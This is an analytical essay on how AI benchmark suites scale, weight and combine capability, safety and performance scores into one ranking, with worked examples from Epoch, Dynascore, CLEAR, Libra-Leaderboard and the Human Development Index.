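The research group Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula depends only on differences, so the zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. That score can shift slightly when Epoch adds other models' results, because it refits the whole set, but one weak new model can't stretch the scale as D did.

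The order of the models seems fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version to its own collection of agent tests, and its ranking agreed well with Epoch's (a rank correlation of 0.84 over 74 models). The distances between models are more doubtful. Epoch says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. Any weighted total that includes the index depends on these distances, so the same doubt applies to it.

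Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture a model's abilities. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* fits four abilities instead of one. In a three-axis suite, a single number is tolerable for capability, where most tests rise and fall together, but fitting safety tests to the same number would be a serious mistake. The calculation would treat a model that is excellent at mathematics and bad at refusing harmful requests as a model of middling ability, and would count its safety failure as error.

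### How spread changes the weights

A ranking depends on the differences between models, so even when the axes have equal weights, an axis on which the models differ widely affects the ranking more than one on which they are close together.

The ten models in *EvalSafetyGap* show how strong this effect can be. Their capability scores range only from 0.86 to 0.92, while their scores for robustness, meaning resistance to attackers who get 100 attempts, range from 0.15 to 0.52. In an equally weighted total, capability can separate two models by at most 0.03 and robustness by up to 0.185, about six times as much. The total therefore ranks the models in almost the same order as robustness alone. Capability breaks one tie, between Grok 4 and Qwen 3.5, and swaps the bottom two models. It would need about 86% of the weight to affect the total as much as robustness does.

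Min-max scaling with the minimum and maximum taken from the panel would equalise the spreads, but it would also stretch a capability difference of one hundredth, which could easily be noise, to a sixth of the whole scale. GPT-5.3 would then replace Llama 4 at the top. The OECD warns generally about this effect of min-max scaling on scores that lie close together.

These results do not rank the actual models, because 13 of the panel's 70 entries are estimates, including Llama 4's capability score. In a separate check, the paper classifies the 100-attempt figure as directly reported for only two of the ten models.

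A wide spread in scores doesn't always need correcting. If ten models are about equally capable, a buyer should choose between them on safety, and the unscaled total reflects that. The total is misleading when the capability scores are close only because the test is saturated, or when readers take "50% capability" to mean that capability determined half of the outcome. A suite's designers can prevent the second mistake by publishing, next to each weight, the weight multiplied by the gap between the best and worst models' scores.

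### Rare failures on a percentage scale

Percentages work badly for safety when failures are rare. A system that handles 99.9% of harmful requests safely and one that handles 99.0% differ by only 0.9 points, but the second fails ten times as often. Over a million harmful requests, it would fail 10,000 times instead of 1,000. If the total weights capability and safety equally, a 0.9-point lead in capability would offset those 9,000 extra failures.

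A logarithmic scale makes the difference visible. In the last column below, a system that always fails scores 0 and one that fails once in 10,000 requests scores 1, so each tenfold cut in failures adds 0.25.

| Handled safely | Failures per 1,000 | Percentage score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.500 | 0.075 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.900 | 0.250 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.999 | 0.750 |

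The two scales can rank the same improvements in opposite order. Going from 50% to 90% prevents 400 failures per 1,000 requests, and going from 99% to 99.9% prevents nine, yet the second improvement earns more on the logarithmic scale. If every failure does about the same harm, the percentage scale is the right measure of harm, and the designer should adjust the weight to account for its small differences. The logarithmic scale makes more sense for comparing systems that are already good, especially where a single failure could be very serious. It also changes the exchange rate drastically. With equal weights, it would now take 25 points of capability to offset a drop from 99.9% to 99.0%.

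In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent harmful requests to 12 models, first plainly and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. The wrapping raised the success rate by 7.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 59.0 for a very small Qwen model, so the small model looked almost eight times as badly affected. Pal also used log-odds, the logarithm of successful attacks divided by failed ones. On that scale the rises were 1.7 and 2.9, and all the other models fell between them. The jailbreaks had multiplied the odds of a successful attack several times over for every model, and the small model had started with a higher success rate.

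Logarithms enlarge small errors at the safe end of the scale along with small differences. In the same study, the safest models complied with only 1.8% of the plain requests, according to the automatic judge. If the judge wrongly flagged slightly more than 1.8% of harmless replies, all of those models' recorded failures could have been false positives, and the calculation would have been meaningless.

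Logarithmic scales also require many test prompts. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 requests has about a 37% chance of passing a 1,000-prompt test without a failure, and a failure rate of zero has no logarithm. Designers should therefore fix the lowest failure rate on the scale in advance, and set it no lower than the test can measure. According to MLCommons, the official AILuminate test has 12,000 private prompts, so its 0.1% threshold corresponds to 12 violations, which is enough to tell 0.1% from 1%. A test of 200 prompts is too small to do this, because it would produce two failures on average at 1% and usually none at 0.1%. For a test that small, publishing the number of failures and the number of prompts is better than publishing a scaled score.

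## Choosing the weights

Once the scores are on a common scale, the designer has to decide how much each axis counts. In a weighted sum, the weights determine how many points on one axis make up for a point lost on another. Suppose capability has a weight of 0.5, safety 0.2 and performance 0.3. A system that drops one point on safety loses 0.2 points of its total, and it can recover them by gaining 0.4 points on capability, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. One point of safety is therefore worth 0.4 points of capability. Similarly, one point of performance is worth 1.5 points of safety, since 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5.

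These rates are easier to judge in the original units. Suppose the safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that a system refuses, and the performance score falls from 100 for a free system to 0 for one that costs ten cents per task. Saving one cent per task then adds ten points to the performance score, which offsets refusing 15 fewer of every 100 harmful requests. Many people who would approve a 20% weight for safety would reject that trade.

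The OECD likewise warns that people who choose weights for indices comparing countries usually mean them to show importance, but the weights act as trade-offs when the scores are added. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show how much a score's weight can differ from its importance, using the example of a university dean who rates her staff on publications, teaching and administration. She scales the three scores to have the same spread and gives each a weight of one third. But people who do well at teaching also tend to do well at administration (a correlation of 0.7), while publications are unrelated to either. Teaching then accounts for 66% of the variation in the total and publications for only 23%, so a researcher could fairly complain that the index undervalues research.

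Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that the weights hardly ever matched the components' actual influence. Often no set of positive weights would have produced the influence that the designers wanted. Designers of a benchmark suite should therefore ask separately which trade-offs they accept and which axis most affects the ranking. If the answers conflict, the accepted trade-offs should take priority, because they determine whether the suite ranks each pair of systems correctly.

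### Equal weights

The most common method is to weight everything equally. The OECD warns that this can disguise a lack of evidence for any weights at all. Giving capability, safety and performance a third of the weight each also means that a one-point gain in capability offsets a one-point loss in safety, and that trade-off needs as much justification as any other.

The designer also has to decide whether to give equal weight to each test or to each axis. In a suite with nine capability tests, three safety tests and two performance measures, weighting every test equally gives capability 64% of the total, safety 21% and performance 14%. If the three axes have equal weight instead, each safety test counts three times as much as a capability test.

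Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives its four categories equal weight. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for 25% of the total, although knowledge work has three tests and the others have two. Tests within a category have different weights. In coding, for example, FrontierCode counts for 15% of the total and Terminal-Bench for 10%.

One test in the general category asks factual questions. Accuracy on it counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding made-up answers counts for 5%. A model whose hallucination rate (a measure of how often it makes up answers) was 20 percentage points higher than a rival's would lose only one point of the index, and could regain it by scoring seven points higher on FrontierCode. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were also one point apart when the company launched this version. Accepting more made-up answers in exchange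 for better coding may suit a programmer whose tests catch most mistakes, but a company that answers customers' legal questions should calculate its own total.

Equal weights do little harm when test scores rise and fall together, because most reasonable weights then give nearly the same ranking. The choice of weights matters more when the tests measure different dangers. CAIS averages six tests in its risk score, so a model that starts answering more hazardous virology questions can keep the same score by improving on any of the other five tests. Equal weights are hard to defend across capability, safety and performance, because a point of capability matters as much as a point of safety only if the designer happened to choose scales that make them equal.

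### Asking experts

Designers can instead ask experts to set the weights. In budget allocation, the simplest procedure that the OECD describes, each expert divides 100 points among the components, and the average allocations become the weights. The experts can repeat the exercise until their answers converge. The method is quick and easy to explain, and works for up to about ten or twelve components.

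In another procedure, the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare two components at a time and rate their relative importance on a scale from 1 to 9. Three axes require three comparisons. If an expert thinks that safety matters twice as much as capability, and capability three times as much as performance, then safety should matter six times as much as performance, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An expert who then says that safety matters only twice as much as performance has contradicted the first two answers. The method measures how inconsistent the answers are, so the designer can ask again.

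The choice of weighting method can change rankings considerably. The OECD applied several methods to an index of countries' technological achievement. Finland came first with every method, but Korea came fifth with equal weights, fourth with budget allocation and second with pairwise comparisons, while the Netherlands came sixth, eighth and eleventh. The pairwise comparisons put more than 20% of the weight on each of two components, one of which was technology exports.

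Both procedures treat experts' judgments of importance as exchange rates between scores, so the experts may never see the trade-offs they have approved. The OECD adds that experts may give more points to whatever they think needs urgent action. The choice of experts also affects the weights. The handbook recommends people who know the whole subject, such as biodiversity experts rather than bird experts for a biodiversity index. Server engineers would probably give speed more weight than safety researchers would.

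Researchers who use conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, ask a question closer to the right one. They have people choose between whole options, then calculate exchange rates from the choices. For example, a tester could show hospital managers pairs of invented systems with the same performance score. Suppose the managers consider a system that scores 80 on capability and 90 on safety as good as one that scores 84 and 80. Then they value ten points of safety as much as four points of capability, which is the rate of 0.4 from the opening example.

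The OECD cites a quality-of-life index for Istanbul that used this technique. The technique takes more work than handing out points because people have to judge many combinations. It also assumes that a gain on one axis can always make up for a loss on another, so a manager who would reject any system scoring below 80 on safety can't express that requirement through a weight.

### Exchange rates taken from the tested models

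Ma and colleagues tried to avoid asking anyone. For the default setting of their Dynascore, they estimated the exchange rates from the models on the leaderboard. They sort the models by accuracy and compare each with the next one down. For throughput, memory and each of the other metrics, they calculate

exchange rate = average of (difference in the metric ÷ difference in accuracy),

ignoring minus signs. They divide each metric by its exchange rate, which converts it into points of accuracy, and then add everything up:

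Dynascore = sum of (weight × metric ÷ exchange rate).

The table shows the results of applying the first formula to the published throughput figures for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is favourable. The "constant answer" baseline gives every text the same label.

| Neighbouring models | Difference in accuracy (points) | Difference in throughput (texts per second) | Ratio |
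|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa and RoBERTa | 2.33 | 1.45 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa and T5 | 0.54 | 1.83 | 3.39 |
| T5 and ALBERT | 2.59 | 3.12 | 1.20 |
| ALBERT and BERT | 1.90 | 1.41 | 0.74 |
| BERT and FastText | 15.39 | 23.71 | 1.54 |
| FastText and constant answer | 17.39 | 2.60 | 0.15 |
| Average | | | 1.27 |

Before weighting, one point of accuracy is equivalent to 1.27 texts per second of throughput. Accuracy has four times the default weight of throughput, so making up for one lost point of accuracy in the final score takes about 5.1 more texts per second.

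The largest ratio in the table compares RoBERTa with T5, but RoBERTa is both more accurate and faster, so the ratio doesn't reflect a trade between accuracy and speed. Ma and colleagues include such pairs as a deliberate simplification, and describe the resulting rates as a starting point for users to adjust. They also acknowledge that the rates depend on which models are present. Removing T5 from this leaderboard would lower the average to 0.69 and make each extra text per second worth almost twice as much accuracy.

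Accuracy was given half the weight to keep useless models from ranking well, but this didn't entirely work. A baseline that always gives the same answer scored 57.94 on sentiment analysis, just above FastText with 57.39, although FastText was 17 points more accurate. The baseline gets full marks for fairness and robustness because those tests measure whether a model changes its answer when testers alter a name or introduce a typing error.

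A customised ranking may look absurd to anyone with different needs. Extra weight on throughput and memory lifted FastText above T5 and to within 0.6 points of the leader, DeBERTa, though FastText was 23 points less accurate than DeBERTa. An engineer who has to fit a model into a very small device might still want that ranking.

Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2022), in *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, used the same formula to rank search systems on accuracy, cost and delay. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a medium setting of a system called ColBERTv2 led a cheaper setting by 19.127 to 19.118 on one test set. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the cheaper setting won. The weights therefore changed the order of systems with close scores, but BM25, a simple keyword method, won only when accuracy had almost no weight.

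The method is much less suitable for safety, because its rates describe what developers have built rather than what anyone ought to accept. Kadadekar's GPTQ version of Mistral 7B, for example, lost about 47 points of refusal for each point of quality. On a leaderboard with only that version and the original, the formula would count 47 points of refusal as equal to one point of quality. It would give safety less weight as developers lost more of it for each point of quality.

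### Putting a price on errors and delay

Money provides a common unit that buyers already understand. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, ask the organisation that will use a model how much it would pay to avoid one error, one second of delay or one unanswered request. The average cost of a request is then

charge for the model + (price of delay × seconds) + (price of an error × error rate) + (price of no answer × share of requests unanswered).

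The model with the lowest total cost is the best choice. A hospital using a model to write medical notes might set the cost of an error at more than $100 and the cost of a minute's delay at $1. An online shop might set the cost of an error in its search results at $1 but lose customers if the results take an extra tenth of a second.

The example below compares two invented systems that answer every request, with delay priced at $1 per minute.

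| | Fast system | Careful system |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per request | $0.02 | $0.30 |
| Waiting time | 10 seconds ($0.17) | 60 seconds ($1.00) |
| Error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Average cost if an error costs $1 | $0.29 | $1.34 |
| Average cost if an error costs $100 | $10.19 | $5.30 |

The two systems cost the same overall when an error costs about $19. The buyer therefore only needs to judge whether an error costs more or less than that. Zellinger and Thomson likewise recommend calculating the best model for a range of error costs, since the same model is often best across a wide range.

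Zellinger and Thomson tested six models, all since superseded, on 500 of the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark. The three models that reasoned at length made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. If delay cost nothing, these three were the better choice once an error cost more than 20 cents, according to the paper's detailed results (its summary gives one cent). If each minute of delay cost $5, the threshold rose to about $10. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating human work should usually buy the most capable model available. That seems right for work in which a mistake costs more than a few dollars, but mathematics questions are weak evidence about other kinds of work, and the test did not cover safety.

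Their example shows why this method is riskier for safety. To price an error in medical diagnosis, they start with an average malpractice payout of about $500,000. They estimate that doctors face one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, that two-thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error, and that doctors make one error per 100 diagnoses. About one error in 1,500 therefore leads to a lawsuit, and the average error costs $333.

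That figure is the expected legal bill. The other 1,499 patients who received a wrong diagnosis add nothing to it. The price is low because Zellinger and Thomson define it as what the organisation would pay to avoid an error, and most of the harm falls on other people. The same is true of many safety failures. If a chatbot helps a fraudster write a convincing email, the victim may have no connection with the company that runs the chatbot.

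A designer could also set a price for harmful replies that includes harm to outsiders. If the fast system gives one seriously harmful reply per 100,000 requests, a price of $10,000 per harmful reply would add ten cents to the average cost of a request. A price of $10 million would add $100 and outweigh everything else in the table. Reasonable people could defend either price, or a much higher one, for a reply that helps with a weapon. Money is a good way to weigh capability against performance, but it can't settle how much safety should count when the harm is rare and grave.

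### Fitting weights to outcomes

In principle, a designer could learn the weights from experience. A company would record the three scores of every system it deployed and note how well each one worked out over the following year, including accidents, complaints and money saved. It would then use regression to find the weights that made the total score best predict those outcomes.

The method needs many deployments, and the worst outcomes are rare. If a company follows 40 systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident during the year, there is a 67% chance that none of them has one. In that case the regression would give safety little weight, even if a single accident could ruin the company. If safer systems were also slower, the weight might even be negative. Fitted weights therefore work better for frequent outcomes, such as customers giving up on a chatbot, than for disasters.

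### The CLEAR framework

Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared a composite score with expert opinion. The score, called CLEAR, is for AI agents that do office work, and combines five dimensions:

- Cost is the average cost of a task.
- Latency is the time an agent takes to finish a task.
- Efficacy is the share of tasks that it completes correctly.
- Assurance covers security and compliance with company policy.
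- Reliability is the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row.

Each dimension has a weight of 0.2 by default. Efficacy and reliability both belong to capability, and cost and latency both belong to performance, so capability and performance get 0.4 each and safety gets only 0.2. Mehta suggests weights of 0.4 for reliability and 0.3 for assurance in financial services, and 0.35 for latency in systems that deal with customers. Mehta doesn't explain where these numbers come from or how to divide the remaining weight.

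Mehta ran six agents on 300 tasks in customer support, data analysis, process automation, software development, compliance and coordination between departments. To measure reliability, each agent repeated 60 of the tasks ten times. The paper prints no composite scores, so the last two columns of the table give scores calculated from the paper's formula and figures, using policy compliance as the assurance score. For financial services, cost, latency and efficacy each get a weight of 0.1.

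| Agent | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Seconds per task | Policy compliance | Reliability | Total, equal weights | Total, financial services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 72.8% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | 4.2 | 0.85 | 52.1% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | 6.8 | 0.88 | 64.5% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 55.7% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
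| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | 8.4 | 0.89 | 58.3% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | 12.7 | 0.91 | 61.2% | 0.45 | 0.59 |

With equal weights, ReAct-GPT-o3 ranks second, although it completed the fewest tasks, was the least reliable and had the second-worst policy compliance. Reflexion ranks last despite completing the most tasks and having the second-best policy compliance. Cost and latency dominate the ranking because CLEAR rescales them to span 0 to 1, while policy compliance varies only from 0.82 to 0.93. Their wider spread has the same effect as giving them larger weights.

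To test the framework, 15 people who lead AI deployments each judged the results on 40 tasks and rated how ready the agents were for use. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with CLEAR, 0.58 with efficacy and cost together, and 0.41 with efficacy alone. The ratings are opinions about readiness, and the study didn't follow any agent into production, though Mehta presents the result as evidence that CLEAR predicts success there.

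Mehta did not fit the weights to the ratings and leaves learning them to future work. This makes the correlation more credible, because nobody tuned the formula to raise it. However, the paper reports no other weights for comparison, so the correlation is no reason to prefer weights of 0.2 each. The experts valued reliability most, followed by policy compliance and cost, which fits poorly with equal weights.

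Six agents are also too few to show much. The paper doesn't state how many data points each correlation uses. If each agent is one point, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.06 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83, and −0.60 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.41. These intervals overlap so much that CLEAR's advantage could be due to chance. If each rating is a separate point, there are many more points, but they still cover only six agents.

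No one could reliably learn the weights from these agents either. A regression with five weights and a constant can match any six ratings exactly, even random ones. Domain-Tuned, a Llama model trained for this kind of work, would also have ranked first with nearly any weights, because it beats the others on every dimension except efficacy. With the other four weights equal, it would stay first until efficacy had about 91% of the total weight.

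The paper also misidentifies the Pareto front. It marks ReAct-GPT-o3 as Pareto-optimal, although Domain-Tuned beats it in every column. Reflexion belongs on the front because it completed more tasks than any other agent, so no agent beats or equals it on every measure. The paper leaves it out because Plan-Execute completes a comparable share of tasks for much less money. ReAct-GPT4 belongs on the front too, since the only agent that completed more tasks, Reflexion, was slower and more expensive.

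The efficacy figures are in doubt. When the paper's results by task type for three agents are weighted by the number of tasks of each type, they average 73.4% for Domain-Tuned, 70.7% for Plan-Execute and 70.5% for ReAct-GPT4. The paper's overall figures rank the three in the opposite order. CLEAR offers some evidence that experienced buyers look beyond accuracy, but it gives designers no basis for choosing particular weights.

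### Letting users choose

Users can set their own weights, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed. This works well for choices that affect only the user, such as how heavily to weight speed.

However, users can weight only what the tool includes. In September 2026, the Artificial Analysis home page offered a recommender that matched models to a user's priorities across intelligence, speed and cost. Safety was not an option, so it had zero weight whatever the user preferred. The company did not launch its Safety Index until December. Before using such a tool, it is worth checking whether it has a setting for safety.

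Letting users set their own weights would solve only part of the problem. A company that runs a public chatbot keeps all the savings from a cheaper model, while other people may suffer from its harmful replies. The company could set the safety weight to zero and get a ranking that serves its own interests. Users can also adjust the weights until the model they already wanted comes first. A suite that lets users choose the weights should show the default ranking alongside the customised one, and report safety scores even when the user gives them no weight.

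Default weights matter too, because busy users may never change them. On Dynaboard, the people responsible for each task set its defaults. A publisher with varied readers could instead offer a few named sets of weights, such as one for medical use and one for bulk document processing, and explain the trade-offs in each.

### Who should decide, and when

Who should set an exchange rate between scores depends on who bears the loss. A buyer bears the loss from both errors in ordinary work and slow replies, so it can reasonably decide how to trade capability against performance. A wider group should decide how much safety counts. The OECD handbook says that for an index combining economic, social and environmental scores, the "experts" on the top-level weights should be ordinary voters, because the choice is political. Specialists should still weight the tests within each part.

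A hospital could follow the same principle by having doctors weight the medical tests and having a panel that includes patients decide how much safety counts by choosing between pairs of systems. A developer should not set the weights for a ranking that includes its own models. Independent publishers should explain their reasons for the weights they choose, because they make value judgements too. Artificial Analysis, for example, gave refusals extra weight in its Safety Index.

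Whoever chooses the weights should do so before seeing the results. In the earlier invented example, three systems tied at 70 with equal weights. Their scores for capability, safety and performance were 90, 50 and 70 for A; 70, 70 and 70 for B; and 65, 85 and 60 for C. Someone who knows these scores can find reasonable weights that make any one of the three win.

| Weights for capability, safety and performance | A | B | C | Reason a designer could give |
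|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 67.5 | The system has to do the work |
| 0.20, 0.25, 0.55 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 | Customers leave when replies are slow |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 73.8 | Mistakes could hurt people |

None of these reasons is dishonest in itself, and a designer who likes system B may sincerely come to believe the second. Outsiders can't tell a principled choice from a convenient one unless the designer published the weights first.

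A designer who fixes the weights before seeing any scores can't know how much influence each axis will have, and may later discover that a test is saturated or that two tests measure the same thing. A trial run avoids most of these problems. The designer can score a few older systems that won't be in the ranking, check the spreads and correlations, and show the panel what its weights would mean in refusals, seconds and cents. The designer then publishes the weights with a date and starts testing the candidates. If a serious fault appears after that, the designer can change the weights, but should publish the totals under both the old and the new ones.

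## How the combining formula can hide a failure

After setting the weights, a designer still has to choose a formula for combining the scores. Most suites use a weighted average, which can rank a system that fails completely on one axis above a system that does reasonably well on all of them. Other formulas make this less likely, but each has weaknesses. If averaging within an axis has already hidden a failure, no formula for combining the axes can reveal it.

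### A proof for every weighted average

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves this in a few lines. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the proof applies to any two or more scores between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose a weighted average gives the critical axis weight w. A system that scores 0 on that axis and 1 on every other axis has a total of 1 − w. A second system that scores b on every axis has a total of b, so the first system ranks above it whenever b is less than 1 − w. Because the other axes have some weight, w is less than 1, so there is always some b above zero that meets this condition.

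In a weighted average with equal weights, a system that scores 0 on safety and 1 on capability and performance totals 0.667, which beats a system that scores 0.66 on all three. If safety gets half the weight, the unsafe system's total falls to 0.5, so it loses to the 0.66 system but still beats one that scores 0.49 on all three. Safety would need more than 70% of the weight for a system that scores 0.3 on all three to rank above the unsafe one.

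An average hides a failure more easily as the number of tests grows. If ten tests are equally weighted, a system that scores 0 on one and 1 on the other nine still averages 0.9.

Real systems rarely score exactly 0 or 1, so the proof shows that a weighted average can hide a failure, but not how often this happens. Lonkar concludes only that a composite score can rank systems that someone has already found acceptable, but can't show that a system is acceptable.

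### Four formulas on the same three systems

The invented systems from the discussion of scaling show a milder version of the problem. Their scores for capability, safety and performance are 0.92, 0.50 and 0.90 for A; 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70 for B; and 0.66, 0.95 and 0.62 for C. With equal weights, a designer could combine them in at least four ways:

- The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. For A, it is (0.92 + 0.50 + 0.90) ÷ 3, or 0.773.
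- The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. For A, the product is 0.414 and its cube root is 0.745.
- The distance formula measures how far a system is from perfect scores. A falls short of 1 by 0.08, 0.50 and 0.10. The squares of these shortfalls average 0.0888, the square root of that is 0.298, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.702.
- The lowest-axis formula takes the worst of the three scores, which for A is 0.50.

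| Formula | A | B | C | Winner | A beats B if A's safety is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.773 | 0.760 | 0.743 | A | 0.46 |
| Geometric mean | 0.745 | 0.759 | 0.730 | B | 0.53 |
| Distance from perfect | 0.702 | 0.756 | 0.704 | B | 0.60 |
| Lowest axis | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.62 | B | 0.70 |

A wins only under the arithmetic mean, because the other three formulas penalise uneven scores. Under the distance formula, A even falls just behind C. A's squared safety shortfall is 0.25, while its other two squared shortfalls total less than 0.02.

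The last column changes only A's safety score. B's safety score is 0.78, and A could win with a lower one under every formula, even the lowest-axis formula, because B's lowest score is for performance. None of the formulas sets a minimum safety score for every system, as a gate would.

The lowest-axis formula ignores every score except the lowest, even though it looks the strictest. Suppose two systems both score 0.90 on capability and 0.60 on performance, but one scores 0.61 on safety and the other 0.99. Both get 0.60 overall because performance is their lowest score, and this hides the very large difference in safety.

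Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, give another reason to avoid the arithmetic mean. They combine four measures of whether a model's written reasoning supports its answer. If three are 0.9 and the fourth is zero, the arithmetic mean is still about 0.68, which they consider far too high. They also reject using the lowest score as the combined score, because a single badly calibrated measure could then decide the result. That is a serious drawback for a suite whose safety scores come from an error-prone automatic judge. They choose the geometric mean on principle, and have no results yet to show that it works better.

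### Measuring the distance from perfect scores

Li and colleagues use the distance formula in Libra-Leaderboard, which ranked 26 models from 14 organisations in its first release. If x is a model's safety score and y its capability score,

total = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) ÷ 2).

Following work by Zeleny in 1974, *An alternative approach to measure HDI* proposed the same idea for comparing countries, also because it rewards even development over lopsided development.

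Li and colleagues compared the distance formula with two others. They rejected the simple average because a developer who raises one score and ignores the other gains as much as one who improves both. They also rejected the root mean square, which averages the squares of the scores and takes the square root, because it doesn't actively promote balance. This understates the problem, because the root mean square rewards imbalance. A model with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 would get 0.728, ahead of a model with 0.7 on both. The distance formula gives the two models 0.639 and 0.7, so it is the best of the three for encouraging developers to improve their lower score.

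The distance formula still gives a positive score to a model that fails completely on one axis. A model with perfect capability and no safety gets 1 − √(1 ÷ 2), or 0.293, and ranks above a model that scores 0.29 on both. This is an improvement on the simple average, which would give the unsafe model 0.5. But the unsafe model's score rises as a designer adds axes on which it does well. If it scores zero on safety and is perfect elsewhere, it gets 0.423 with three axes and 0.684 with ten.

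### Small losses from a high safety score

The formulas that penalise low scores most can penalise a drop from a high score very little. The table below shows how many points of capability a system would have to gain to make up for a nine-point loss of safety. The system starts with a capability of 0.80, the two axes are weighted equally, and a point is 0.01.

| Formula | Safety falls from 0.60 to 0.51 | Safety falls from 0.99 to 0.90 |
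|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Geometric mean | 14.1 | 8.0 |
| Distance from perfect | No gain is enough | 2.7 |
| Lowest axis | No gain is enough | 0 |

If the safety score is the share of harmful requests that the system handles safely, the loss in the last column means ten times as many failures. Under the arithmetic mean, a nine-point gain in capability is needed to offset that loss, and under every other formula a smaller gain is enough. The distance formula requires a gain of under three points, because a shortfall of 0.10 becomes only 0.01 when squared. The lowest-axis formula requires no gain, because capability is the lower score both before and after the loss.

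The geometric mean gives only a small penalty here because it responds to percentage changes. As Shukla and colleagues point out, a given percentage change in one component always has the same percentage effect on the total. A drop from 0.60 to 0.51 is a 15% fall, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.90 is only a 9% fall, even though the failure rate has risen from 1% to 10%.

Changing the scale solves this problem better than changing the formula. On the logarithmic scale described earlier, a system that handles 99% of harmful requests safely scores 0.50, and one that handles 90% safely scores 0.25. Raising capability from 0.80 to a perfect 1 would not make up for that drop in safety under any of the four formulas. A designer who expects most systems to be fairly safe should therefore choose the safety scale before the formula.

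### Zeros that come from the scale

Under a geometric mean, a zero on any axis makes the total zero. This is sensible if a zero means that the system is useless or dangerous, but scaling can also give a zero to a system that is neither.

If a designer rescales each axis so that the best of A, B and C gets a 1 and the worst gets a 0, A gets a zero for safety and C gets zeros for capability and performance. Both then score zero overall, and B wins with 0.46 only because it was not last on any axis. C gets a zero for capability even though its original score of 0.66 was far from a complete failure.

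Fixing the end points in advance prevents one system's scores from changing another's, but a small difference near the zero point can still change a system's total substantially. Suppose a designer sets the zero point for safety at 0.50 so that a system that refuses everything gets no credit. System A, which scored 0.50 on safety, then gets a total of zero. If it had scored 0.51, its total would be 0.25. That difference of 0.01 in the safety score is well within the margin of error of most safety tests, so measurement error alone could make a poor system look worthless.

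Some designers add a small amount to every score to avoid zeros. UNDP notes that the geometric mean "does not allow zero values", and adds a year to people's schooling when it calculates inequality in education. Shukla and colleagues also add a small constant to each of their measures. In a three-axis suite, the size of the constant can change the total considerably. If a system is perfect on two axes but scores zero on safety, replacing the zero with 0.01 gives a total of 0.22, and replacing it with 0.001 gives 0.10. Because the constant determines how far a complete failure lowers the total, the designer should choose it deliberately and publish it.

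### The change to the Human Development Index

The United Nations faced the same choice in its Human Development Index. For 20 years it took the arithmetic mean of a country's scores for life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 it switched to the geometric mean. Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, explained the reason in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). With the geometric mean, an improvement on one dimension counts for more when the country's score on it is low, whereas with the arithmetic mean it counted the same at any level.

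In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's score unchanged under the new formula if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was about $9,000 a year in the richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened the average life by a year would therefore have raised its score. The old formula also put a low value on longer lives in poor countries, and the switch to the geometric mean lowered it further. The switch reduced the value of an extra year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries.

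Zimbabwe's figure was so low because its income was close to the bottom of the scale, which gave it an income score near zero. A very small rise in income could therefore multiply that score and raise the whole index. Ravallion, in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world’s worst Human Development Index?*, calculated how the country could get from 0.14 to the 0.24 of the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Any one of these changes alone would be enough. Life expectancy could rise from 47 years to 154, schooling could rise to 41 years, or income could rise to $240 per person.

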